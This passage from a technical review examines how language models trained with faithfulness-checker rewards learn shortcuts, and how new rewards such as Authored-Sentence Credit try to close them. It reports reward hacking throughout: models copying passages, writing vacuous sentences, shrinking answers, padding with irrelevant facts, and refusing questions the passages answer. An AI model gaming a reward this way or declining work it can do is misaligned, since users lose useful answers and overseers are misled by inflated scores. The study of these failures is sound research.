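This could be a flaw in the checker, since such models tend to accept claims that share many words with the source. But human annotators of RAGTruth marked errors in 13.7% of the sentences in the tenth of the data with the least copying, compared with 0.6% in the tenth with the most. Copying does prevent errors, so a more accurate checker would probably still favour it.

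### Earlier signs in summarization

Summarization researchers had met both problems before. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked whether summarizers had become more faithful or were just copying more. They sorted a dataset by how many of each reference summary's words came from the source, divided it into quarters, and trained a copy of the same summarizer on each quarter. On Gigaword, a set of news headlines, human ratings of faithfulness rose from 71.8% for the model that copied least to 89.2% for the one that copied most. None of these models was trained specifically for faithfulness.

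They used these models as a control for methods meant to improve faithfulness. One of these, loss truncation, ignores training examples that the model predicts very poorly. It raised faithfulness on Gigaword from 83.3% to 87.2%, but also raised the share of words taken from the source from 76.1% to 79.6%. Interpolating between the control models gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% for an ordinary summariser that copies that much, so the extra copying could account for the entire gain. However, faithfulness can also improve without more copying. When they used human judgments to pick the most faithful of four summaries, with ties going to the one that copied least, faithfulness reached 98% with much less copying than the ordinary model.

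Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a summariser using a checker's score as a reward. The checker, a natural language inference model, gave each summary one score for how likely the article was to support all of it. A second term penalised drift from the original summariser. With a weak penalty, the share of XSum summaries that the checker accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and the average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. With a stronger penalty, the share reached only 83.2% and the length hardly changed.

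The team inspected 60 cases in which the checker's verdict changed during training, to see how the summaries had improved. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, one early summary reported that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park, and a later one mentioned only the arrests. In another 13 cases, the model had replaced a specific phrase with a vaguer one, such as writing that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of that they landed in Florida.

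This did not necessarily make the summaries less useful to readers. Human raters judged that 78.0% of the weakly penalised model's summaries covered the important points, compared with 61.6% for the original summariser. The weakly penalised model had 11 billion parameters. A version with 220 million parameters, trained under the stronger penalty, degenerated and produced summaries half as long as the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can adapt to a new reward without losing its other skills, and that its larger reference model also gives lower scores to uninformative text.

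### Training a model to raise the share of supported sentences

Pham and colleagues ran the most direct test for retrieved documents. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. The prompt asked for a complete answer in the model's own words and told it to say so if the passages did not contain the answer. The team tried five kinds of training:

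- GRPO with the reward alone.
- GRPO with a KL penalty, the usual name for the penalty on drifting from the reference model.
- GRPO with the KL penalty and a further penalty for copied words.
- DPO on pairs of the untrained model's answers, with the higher-scoring answer preferred.
- DPO on similar pairs whose two answers copied almost equally and differed by at most one sentence in length.

The table shows the results on 948 other ASQA questions. An answer counts as a refusal only if every sentence in it declines to answer. Exact match is the share of ASQA's accepted short answers that appear in the output. All columns except "words" are percentages.

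| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
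| DPO, matched pairs | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO nearly reached the maximum reward, but the answers became much less useful. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% contained no sentences of the model's own. A second checker, not used in training, measured support for the model's remaining sentences at 96.1%, up from 82.5%, so testing only those sentences would have missed the problem.

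The model stopped refusing altogether, so a measure of over-refusal would also have missed the problem. It should have refused some questions, because the passages do not answer every ASQA question. Presumably, it had learned to copy something from the passages whether or not the copied text answered the question.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under the same training. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8% while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The second checker also gave these sentences 99.8%. It did not catch the problem because both checkers correctly accepted these empty sentences.

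### Why the penalties led to refusals

The KL penalty kept the answers closer to their original length and stopped the increase in copying. It also more than doubled the refusals. Pham and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of such training:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of an answer *y* before training, $\pi^*(y)$ is its probability afterwards, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the team's value of 0.04, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0.9, rises by a factor of about 12. At 0.4, the factor would be about 1.3. A stronger penalty reduces the shift but does not change which answers it favors.

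The formula may also explain why refusals rose under the KL penalty but not without it. The untrained model already refused 6.1% of the time, so refusing more often required only a small change in its behaviour. It rarely wrote answers of a dozen copied words, so the penalty would have made such answers harder to learn. This is an inference from the formula, which describes fully optimised training, whereas the actual runs made only one pass through the questions.

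The copy penalty was small. It subtracted 0.071 times the share of copied words from the reward, a weight chosen so that copying would earn no more than writing in the model's own words. For the untrained model's average answer, the deduction was less than 0.03. Yet 64.5% of the trained model's answers were refusals. A refusal copies nothing, so it avoids the deduction, and it usually passes the checker. The average reward could not have reached 92.0% if most refusals had failed.

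In one example, a user asked what Linux is, what it does and why it is popular. The passages described it as an operating system that is secure, fast and reliable for web hosting, and included a description of what operating systems do. The model trained with the copy penalty replied that the passages did not contain the answer. A refusal like this is a false claim about the passages, but checkers are poorly suited to judging claims about what is missing because they check for evidence that supports a sentence.

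### Were the refusals wrong?

A model can refuse more often without becoming more evasive. The KL penalty had its largest effect on questions from outside the training data. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate rose from 4.3% to 45.9% on ELI5 and from 7.3% to 43.7% on ExpertQA, a set of questions from experts in various fields. But an AI judge found that the passages contained the answer to only 248 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions, so many of the new refusals were correct by the definition used here.

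Pham and colleagues had the judge check all the refusals from four models on five sets of questions. With the KL penalty, 79.0% of refusals were on questions that the passages did not answer, slightly worse than the untrained models' 85.4%. The results were much worse with the copy penalty. Models trained with it refused 3,821 times, compared with 575 for the untrained models. The passages at least partly answered 47.2% of the questions that the copy-penalty models refused, so unwarranted refusals rose from about 84 to about 1,800.

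Two AI judges also compared whole answers, and were told to count a refusal as correct when the passages lacked the answer. A score of 50% would mean they liked the trained and untrained models' answers equally. The KL-penalty models scored 43.6% and 43.4%, and the copy-penalty models scored 34.8% and 30.8%. So training made the answers worse even by a standard that accepts warranted refusals.

The form of evasion depended on the model. Under the KL penalty, Qwen3.5-4B refused 75.7% of ELI5 questions, while Llama-3.1-8B refused no more than before but copied more. With the copy penalty, the Llama model refused only 10.4% of ASQA questions but shortened its answers from 24 words to 14. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages could change in another run. The general pattern is better supported, because the two penalties led to more copying, emptier or shorter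 answers, or more refusals in about nine in ten combinations of model and question set.

DPO shortened answers much less than plain GRPO did, and it made refusals rarer or left them unchanged. One likely reason is that DPO learned from a fixed set of the untrained model's answers. In GRPO, the model keeps generating new answers during training, so a shortcut that appears in one round can become stronger in the next. Matching DPO's answer pairs for copying and sentence count did not entirely remove the effect, as answers still fell from 74 words to 60 and copying rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

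### How whole-answer scoring reinforces empty sentences

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. Suppose the model writes two answers about the Marley museum:

- "Bob Marley's home was converted into a museum. It opened on 11 May 1986."
- "It opened on 11 May 1986. That was the fifth anniversary of Marley's death."

The passages support both sentences of the first answer and one sentence of the second, so the rewards are 1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives advantages of 1 and −1. The useful sentence, which gives the date, appears in both answers, so the two effects on it roughly cancel. Training therefore makes the vacuous sentence more likely and the remark about the anniversary less likely.

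Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens, using answers sampled from the untrained models. The table shows the share of sentences that GRPO would make more likely, leaving out those it would push in neither direction because their answer's reward equals the group's average. "Informative" sentences are authored, supported, and not vacuous.

| Kind of sentence | Share made more likely |
|---|---|
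| Informative | 75.5% |
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Vacuous | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 20.7% |

The method separates unsupported sentences from the others quite well. But it barely distinguishes copied sentences from informative ones, and it reinforces most vacuous sentences.

These figures do not fully explain the Llama model's collapse into "A film was made." The counts imply that GRPO would make about 63% of affected sentences more likely, so at first it is slightly less likely to reinforce a vacuous sentence than an average one. Vacuous sentences probably gain their advantage later, because an answer made entirely of them earns the full reward every time, whereas an informative answer sometimes contains an error. Once the model begins to write wholly vacuous answers, training will favour them over most others.

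Scoring each sentence separately would stop a vacuous sentence from benefiting from its neighbours, but the sentence would still earn full marks on its own. Pham and colleagues therefore propose Authored-Sentence Credit, which changes both the unit of scoring and the kinds of sentence that earn credit.

### Checker rewards with other outcomes

A reward based on checking claims does not necessarily make answers short. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions without retrieved passages. A checker split each response into claims and searched the web for support. The reward was $F/(T+1)$, where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims.

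The extra 1 in the denominator was there to avoid division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. If each of the ten sentences in the earlier example contained one claim, the expected reward for the full answer would be 0.80. Keeping only the seven safer sentences would raise it to 0.83, but keeping a single safe sentence would lower it to 0.48.

The results fit this arithmetic. After training on this reward alone, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, and the number of supported claims per response rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Yet GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the original's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment with a related reward, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available,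 and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. This answer is also evasive, despite its length and detail.

The same team also lost content when they selected answers by accuracy alone. They generated ten responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest share of supported claims. That share rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The selected responses also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so selection may not explain the whole loss. For DPO, the team used only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. They explain that the more accurate response tends to be shorter because it lacks the false statements, and that DPO would otherwise teach the model to write shorter answers.

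A reward that strongly encourages refusal does not always cause a collapse either. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it should always earn a 1. Yet in long responses, the trained Qwen3 models made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. When allowed to decline short questions, the 8-billion-parameter model declined more often and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA.

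The team trained with a KL penalty and stopped if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which may have prevented a collapse. The checker also looked only for contradictions, so the model could keep true details that the documents did not mention, which a faithfulness reward would count as errors.

At the other extreme, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a search agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions when each refusal earned a fixed reward of only 0.05. While the agent was still bad at finding answers, the small but certain reward for refusing was probably worth more than the uncertain reward for a correct answer. These results show that the available shortcuts can be identified from the form of the reward. Whether a model takes one also depends on what it can already do, how strongly the training ties it to its original behaviour,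 and when the training stops.

### Four cases for pairs made with and without passages

SSFO uses no checker, so the argument about counting supported sentences does not apply to it. The effect of each training pair depends on whether the passages contain the answer and whether the model could already give that answer without them.

The table lists the main possibilities for the Marley museum question before any filtering. The last column is inferred from the DPO loss rather than measured in an experiment. This loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one when the model has the passages.

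| Passages contain the date? | Model knows it? | Preferred answer (with passages) | Rejected answer (without) | Behaviour the pair favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "1986" | "1986" | A wording or length |
| Yes | No | "1986" | "1987" | Using the passages |
| Yes | No | "1986" | "I don't know" | Answering |
| No | Yes | "The passages do not give the date" | "1986" | Declining |
| No | Yes | "1986", from memory | "1986" | A wording or length |
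| No | No | "The passages do not give the date" | "1987" | Declining |
| No | No | A wrong date from an irrelevant passage | "I don't know" | Over-answering |
| No | No | "The passages do not give the date" | "I don't know" | One refusal over another |

When the passages contain the answer and the model could not have given it without them, training on the pair has the effect a developer would want. When the passages lack the answer, the effect depends on how well the model already behaves. Training teaches the model to decline if it already detects that the date is missing, but if it answers with an irrelevant date, training makes it do so more often.

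Even pairs that correctly favour declining could teach a model to decline more often in general, rather than only when the passages lack the answer. The best safeguard is to include pairs in which the passages contain the answer and the rejected reply is "I don't know". If a developer discards these rejected replies as uninformative but keeps preferred replies that decline, every remaining pair that contrasts answering with declining will favour declining, which makes over-refusal more likely.

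SSFO avoids this imbalance because Tang and colleagues discarded "I don't know" replies from both sides. If the filter matched only that phrase, replies such as "The passages do not give the date" may have remained.

Training on pairs in which both responses are refusals can make a model refuse less often. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, where most pairs were of this kind, training meant solely to make Gemma-2B refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8%. The same mechanism could make warranted refusals less common in retrieval if a developer kept such pairs.

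### How common each case is

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions into the same four cases. It counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly often enough without passages, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the three retrieved passages contained or implied the answer. These are the paper's figures for Llama-3-8B on two collections of questions, converted into percentages.

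| Case | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| In the passages, and known | 12% | 29% |
| In the passages only | 52% | 30% |
| Known only | 3% | 15% |
| Neither | 32% | 26% |

The passages lacked the answer to over a third of the questions in both collections, so cases from which a model can learn to decline or over-answer are not rare. The proportions would differ for another retriever or model, and may differ for MS MARCO, the source of SSFO's training questions.

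Sun and colleagues chose the preferred answer for each case by rule instead of leaving the choice to the model. They prefer "I don't know" only when the passages don't contain the answer and the model can't supply it, and they reject it in every other case. When only the model can supply the answer, they prefer the correct but unsupported reply, as in RPO. The method requires reference answers and GPT-4o's judgments, so it is not self-supervised.

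A model trained to decline when it lacks an answer can also decline tasks it has the information to do. In one published example, Tang and colleagues gave a Llama-3-8B model trained with Trust-Align a passage about Michael DenDekker, a member of the New York State Assembly, and asked it to choose a category for the passage, describe its sentiment and list the names in it. The model's output was an apology for not finding an answer in the search results, although the passage contained everything needed. The version trained with SSFO completed the task. Trust-Align uses GPT-4's answers as its preferred examples and explicitly trains the model to refuse, so this failure is not evidence against self-made pairs.

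### Evidence from self-made pairs

The direct evidence that training on self-made examples causes evasion is weak. RHIO reduced claim recall on long explanations, but only its unfaithful training answers came from the model itself, while the faithful ones came from a larger model. The DPO runs by Pham and colleagues used only the trained model's own answers, and they shortened answers and increased copying. But a checker ranked those pairs, so the results provide little evidence about pairs ranked by whether the model had access to the passages when it answered.

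The case analysis suggests that SSFO is more likely to encourage over-answering than over-refusal. After the filter, nearly all the preferred replies attempt an answer, even when the passages don't contain one. Comparing the lengths of the two answers in each of the roughly 800 training pairs would show whether SSFO also favours shorter answers, and would require no further training.

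## Can the reward be changed so that evasion does not pay?

Penalties for drifting or copying failed because each blocked only one shortcut. Pham and colleagues therefore changed which sentences earn a reward. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), credits a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it goes beyond the question, and the passages support it. ASC needs a support checker but, unlike CANOE, it doesn't need a known answer to each question.

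### How Authored-Sentence Credit works

For a sentence *s* in an answer to a question *q* with passages *P*, the credit is

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(s) < 0.5] \times \mathbf{1}[g(s,q) < 0.5] \times \phi(g(s,P)), \qquad \phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The copy share $c(s)$ is the proportion of the sentence's words that are in copied runs of at least five words. The checker supplies $g(s,q)$, the probability that the question alone supports the sentence, and $g(s,P)$, the probability that the passages support it.

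The function $\phi$ gives each sentence partial credit based on the checker's confidence. A probability of 0.5 or less earns nothing, 0.7 earns 0.49, 0.9 earns 0.85 and certainty earns 1. A simple pass mark would reward a sentence at 0.51 as much as one at 0.99.

ASC then compares the sentence with every sentence in all the answers sampled for the same question:

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

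Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all those credits. Every word of the sentence receives the advantage $a_s$. The rest of GRPO stays the same, including the KL penalty.

Suppose a model writes two answers to the question about Bob Marley's home, one with three sentences and one with two. The table uses invented checker probabilities. Its last column shows the advantage under ordinary GRPO, where the reward is the share of supported sentences.

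| Answer | Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | ASC advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Bob Marley's home was converted into a museum." | Vacuous | 0 | −0.77 | −1 |
| 1 | "The house in Kingston opened as a museum on 11 May 1986." | Passes, support 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.68 | −1 |
| 1 | "That was the fifth anniversary of Marley's death." | Unsupported | 0 | −0.77 | −1 |
| 2 | "It opened on 11 May 1986." | Copied | 0 | −0.77 | 1 |
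| 2 | "The singer's old house has been a museum since 1986." | Passes, support 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1 |

GRPO makes the most informative sentence less likely because the remark about the anniversary lowers the score of the whole answer. ASC makes that sentence more likely and the remark less likely. Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence failing any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any other sentence earned credit. A vacuous sentence therefore can't be rewarded for the sentences around it.

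The example also shows a drawback. "It opened on 11 May 1986" counts as copied because five of its six words form a run in passage B, yet it is a good answer. There are few other ways to state a date briefly, so ASC suits long explanations better than short factual answers.

The old incentive to drop doubtful sentences also remains in a weaker form, because a sentence's advantage depends on its group's average. If every other sentence in the group had support of 0.95, one with support of 0.7 would get a negative advantage, even though the passages probably support it.

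### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models and two Llama models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two sets and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which they had not used in training. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each sentence the tested model wrote.

In all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the share of unsupported authored sentences, by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer, by a median of 46%. The table gives averages over the five question sets for two of the models. The "sentence reward" also compares sentences with one another, but it gives full credit to any sentence that the checker accepts, including copied and vacuous ones.

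| Model | Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 24.2% | 4.7% |
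| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

The methods differ mainly in how much supported text the model still writes in its own words. They differ little in error rate, which the three rival rewards also lowered by a median of 31% to 36%.

But readers probably don't get 46% more information. Models trained with ASC copied less, so some of their extra authored sentences may reword material they would otherwise have copied. On the three question sets with reference answers, an AI judge split each reference answer into key points and checked how many the models' answers conveyed. The share conveyed rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%.

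Two AI judges also compared whole answers, with 50% meaning no preference. ASC scored 51.0% and 49.1% against the untrained models, and the sentence reward scored 49.5% and 48.0%. ASC therefore avoided the quality loss that the KL and copy penalties caused, but the judges did not find its answers clearly better than the originals.

Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors but found it to be smaller. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model wrote which. They marked 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences as unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC model's, a fall of about a quarter. Gemma's verdicts for the same model and question set implied a fall of 38%. The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers, preferring ASC's answer in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, with 41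 ties.

The direction of the change in error rates after training is more certain than its size, because the absolute rates depend heavily on the evaluator. Pham and colleagues counted an authored sentence as an error only if Gemma assigned almost no probability to its being supported, a rule they chose to match human labels on RAGTruth. For Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5, this gave an error rate of 6.0% before training and 3.4% after. With a smaller checker not used in training, the rates were 29.1% and 21.2%. A third evaluator, AlignScore, showed no improvement in this one case.

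### Which parts of ASC matter

Pham and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of ASC at a time and retrained Qwen3.5-9B.

| Version | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous | Errors on ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| No copy test | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% | 3.5% |
| No vacuity test | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% | 7.5% |
| One advantage for the whole answer | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% | 5.1% |
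| Full credit for any support above 0.5 | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% | 4.4% |

When trained without the copy test, the model copied more than it had before any training. Without the vacuity test, it wrote more vacuous sentences and its error rate on ExpertQA doubled. Replacing partial credit with a pass mark made the least difference. Errors rose on all five question sets, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points, whereas two runs of full ASC with different random seeds differed by up to 1.1 points on a single set.

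The copy test only matches strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A model could exploit this by changing one word in every five. Pham and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of authored sentences just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% to 9.2%, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. But they trained for only one pass through the questions. In the RLME experiments with mathematics, the model learned to persuade its evaluator only after much longer training, so these results don't rule out exploitation with longer training.

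### Answering when the passages lack the answer

ASC nearly eliminated refusals, including warranted ones. On ELI5, Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer 0.3% of the questions after training, although the passages contained the answer to only about a quarter of all the questions.

Under the credit rule, a refusal such as "The passages do not contain the answer" earns zero whether or not the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts it from the question alone, the sentence counts as vacuous. If the checker rejects it, the sentence counts as unsupported. A model therefore earns more from almost any supported sentence on a related subject.

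Gemma was used to compare the untrained models' refusals with the ASC models' answers on questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in the ASC answers were unsupported, but these answers won just 32.3% of 181 comparisons, counting ties as half. They did not give users what they had asked for, and a measure of faithfulness would not detect this kind of over-answering. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for warranted refusals.

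### Rewarding detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues kept the score for the whole answer and added terms for what precision misses. Their models answered without passages. With *F* supported claims out of *T*, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term rewards precision. The second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the last. The third adds $\mu$ if an AI judge rates the answer above one from the original model. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1.

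The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rates come from GPT-4o, which compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. Training used a much smaller judge.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
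| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but it produced the worst answers. The model had added true general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to precision instead raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, and lowered precision by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by only one. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model.

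A calculation helps explain why a heavy weight on detail brought the problem back. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the model adds 20 true but irrelevant ones. The precision term rises from 0.73 to 0.82. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the detail term adds 0.005, for a total gain of 0.093. That is slightly less than the 0.1 the model loses if padding turns a win over the original answer into a loss, so in that case padding lowers the reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the detail term adds 0.05 and the total gain is 0.138, so padding raises the reward even if it loses the comparison.

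*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports trouble balancing detail against accuracy. Models often avoided errors by giving overly brief answers. The team tried two extra rewards, one for giving a more information-dense answer than the original model and the other for making as many claims as the original. One of these approaches produced the lowest accuracy on three factuality benchmarks.

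### Why these answers kept their detail

The precision reward raised the number of supported claims, although similar rewards reduced it elsewhere. But the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 because the model made fewer than half as many unsupported claims.

The 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers, but it matters little after the first few claims. At 70% precision, going from ten claims to thirty raises the first term only from 0.64 to 0.68, so the 1 can't explain why answers that already had dozens of claims gained more. Chen and colleagues describe the model learning to give much shorter answers when rewarded for factuality alone. Their ablation does not show this shortening, perhaps because every version includes the 1.

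GRPO began with the model fine-tuned on its most accurate responses, so some of the increase may simply have restored detail that fine-tuning had removed.

The most important difference is probably where the facts come from. A model that answers from memory can add any true fact it knows, and a web search will often support it. But a model answering from five retrieved passages soon runs out of supported things to say, and adding a true fact from outside them lowers its reward. It is easier for the model to copy from the passages or leave claims out. The ablation therefore doesn't show that precision is a safe reward for retrieval-augmented answers, since rewarding precision made answers worse even when the model could use any fact it knew.

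In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the result with about a tenth of the original training. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual questions, but the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. They caution that they cannot determine from such a short run what full training would do. Removing the relevance term made no measurable difference in their runs.

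Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. This confirms that the reward can favour padding, but it is weak evidence that training caused the padding, because the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, up to 46%. They also used an AI model to label claims as irrelevant, and human annotators agreed with only 55% of those labels.

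### Paying only for answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a different team, Chen and colleagues, give an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with web documents, and 0 otherwise. They instruct the checker not to count omitted information as an error.

Under this binary retrieval-augmented reward, adding a claim can lower the expected reward but never raise it. If a claim has a 50% chance of contradicting the documents, independently of the others, dropping it doubles the expected reward, while dropping a claim that is certain to pass changes nothing. The safest answer is therefore a vacuous sentence or "I don't know".

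The KL penalty preserves detail. Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training makes answers with errors less likely but preserves the relative probabilities of the error-free ones. If a full and a vague answer are both free of errors, and the original model was three times as likely to write the full one, the ideally trained model will be too. By contrast, a reward for the share of supported claims can favour the vague answer whenever it scores slightly higher.

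Short answers can still become more common overall. Suppose the original model writes long answers 80% of the time and short ones 20% of the time, and that 24% of the long answers and 95% of the short ones contain no errors. Error-free long answers then make up 19.2% of its output, and error-free short ones 19.0%. If training removes every answer with an error, about half of the remaining answers will be short, up from 20%. In its lay summary of the method, the team says that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers", which is too strong.

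The experiments confirm this. With a weak KL penalty of 0.001, a model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. With a penalty of 0.003, it kept its quality. The proof can't explain the difference, because at both settings the ideal result contains practically no answers with errors and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Real training, however, works from small samples. If one answer in a group of eight is free of errors, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If that answer is short, training strongly reinforces brevity before the model has had a chance to produce a good long answer.

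### What happened to length and content

With a suitable penalty, the answers became shorter mainly by losing false claims. Biographies by Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims only went from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to 5. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with answers compared by an AI judge, the win rate against a fixed comparison model barely changed, from 59.4% before training to 59.3% after, or from 54.7% to 53.9% when adjusted for length.

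On short questions, training slightly reduced the share answered correctly. When allowed to decline, the trained model did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, while wrong ones fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the model was told to guess, its accuracy stayed at about 20%, so training had not removed its knowledge of the answers it withheld. Most of the new refusals replaced wrong answers, but a few replaced answers the model would have got right.

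Chen and colleagues also trained the model with the earlier work's continuous score, which is based on the share of supported claims. The model's adjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, and its answers became more general. The comparison apparently left out the relevance term, so it is not a fair test of the full reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In the earlier ablation, rewarding precision without that term had also produced worse answers than the original model's.

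Making a reward binary is not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any answer with at least half its claims supported, and quality still fell. When they instead rewarded the share of claims that contradicted nothing, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. They conclude that the checker should judge the answer as a whole and give no partial credit.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each kind of reward as baselines for their own method. Their score combines precision with the number of supported claims, capped at an expected number, so a very short answer scores poorly.

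| Model | Original | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward helped the smaller Qwen models. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of reward. However, the score does not measure relevance, so it would not show the main difference that Chen and colleagues reported.

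The binary reward would need changing before it could train a model to stay faithful to retrieved passages. Its checker accepts anything the documents don't contradict, so the remark about the anniversary of Marley's death would pass. Requiring support for every sentence would exclude that remark, but long answers would then be much less likely to be rewarded, which would push the model further towards short ones. None of these experiments tested this stricter reward.

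## When should a model decline, and how can it be taught to?

Authored-Sentence Credit almost eliminated refusals, including many that were warranted. Before teaching a model to decline, a developer must decide what warrants a refusal. A model meant to be faithful to the retrieved passages should decline whenever they lack the answer, even if it could answer correctly without them. If the goal is truth instead, the model should decline when its answer would probably be wrong, whether that answer comes from the passages or from its training.

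The two goals also need different labels for training. Faithfulness needs a label for whether the passages suffice, while truth needs a reference answer.

### Measuring both errors on the same question

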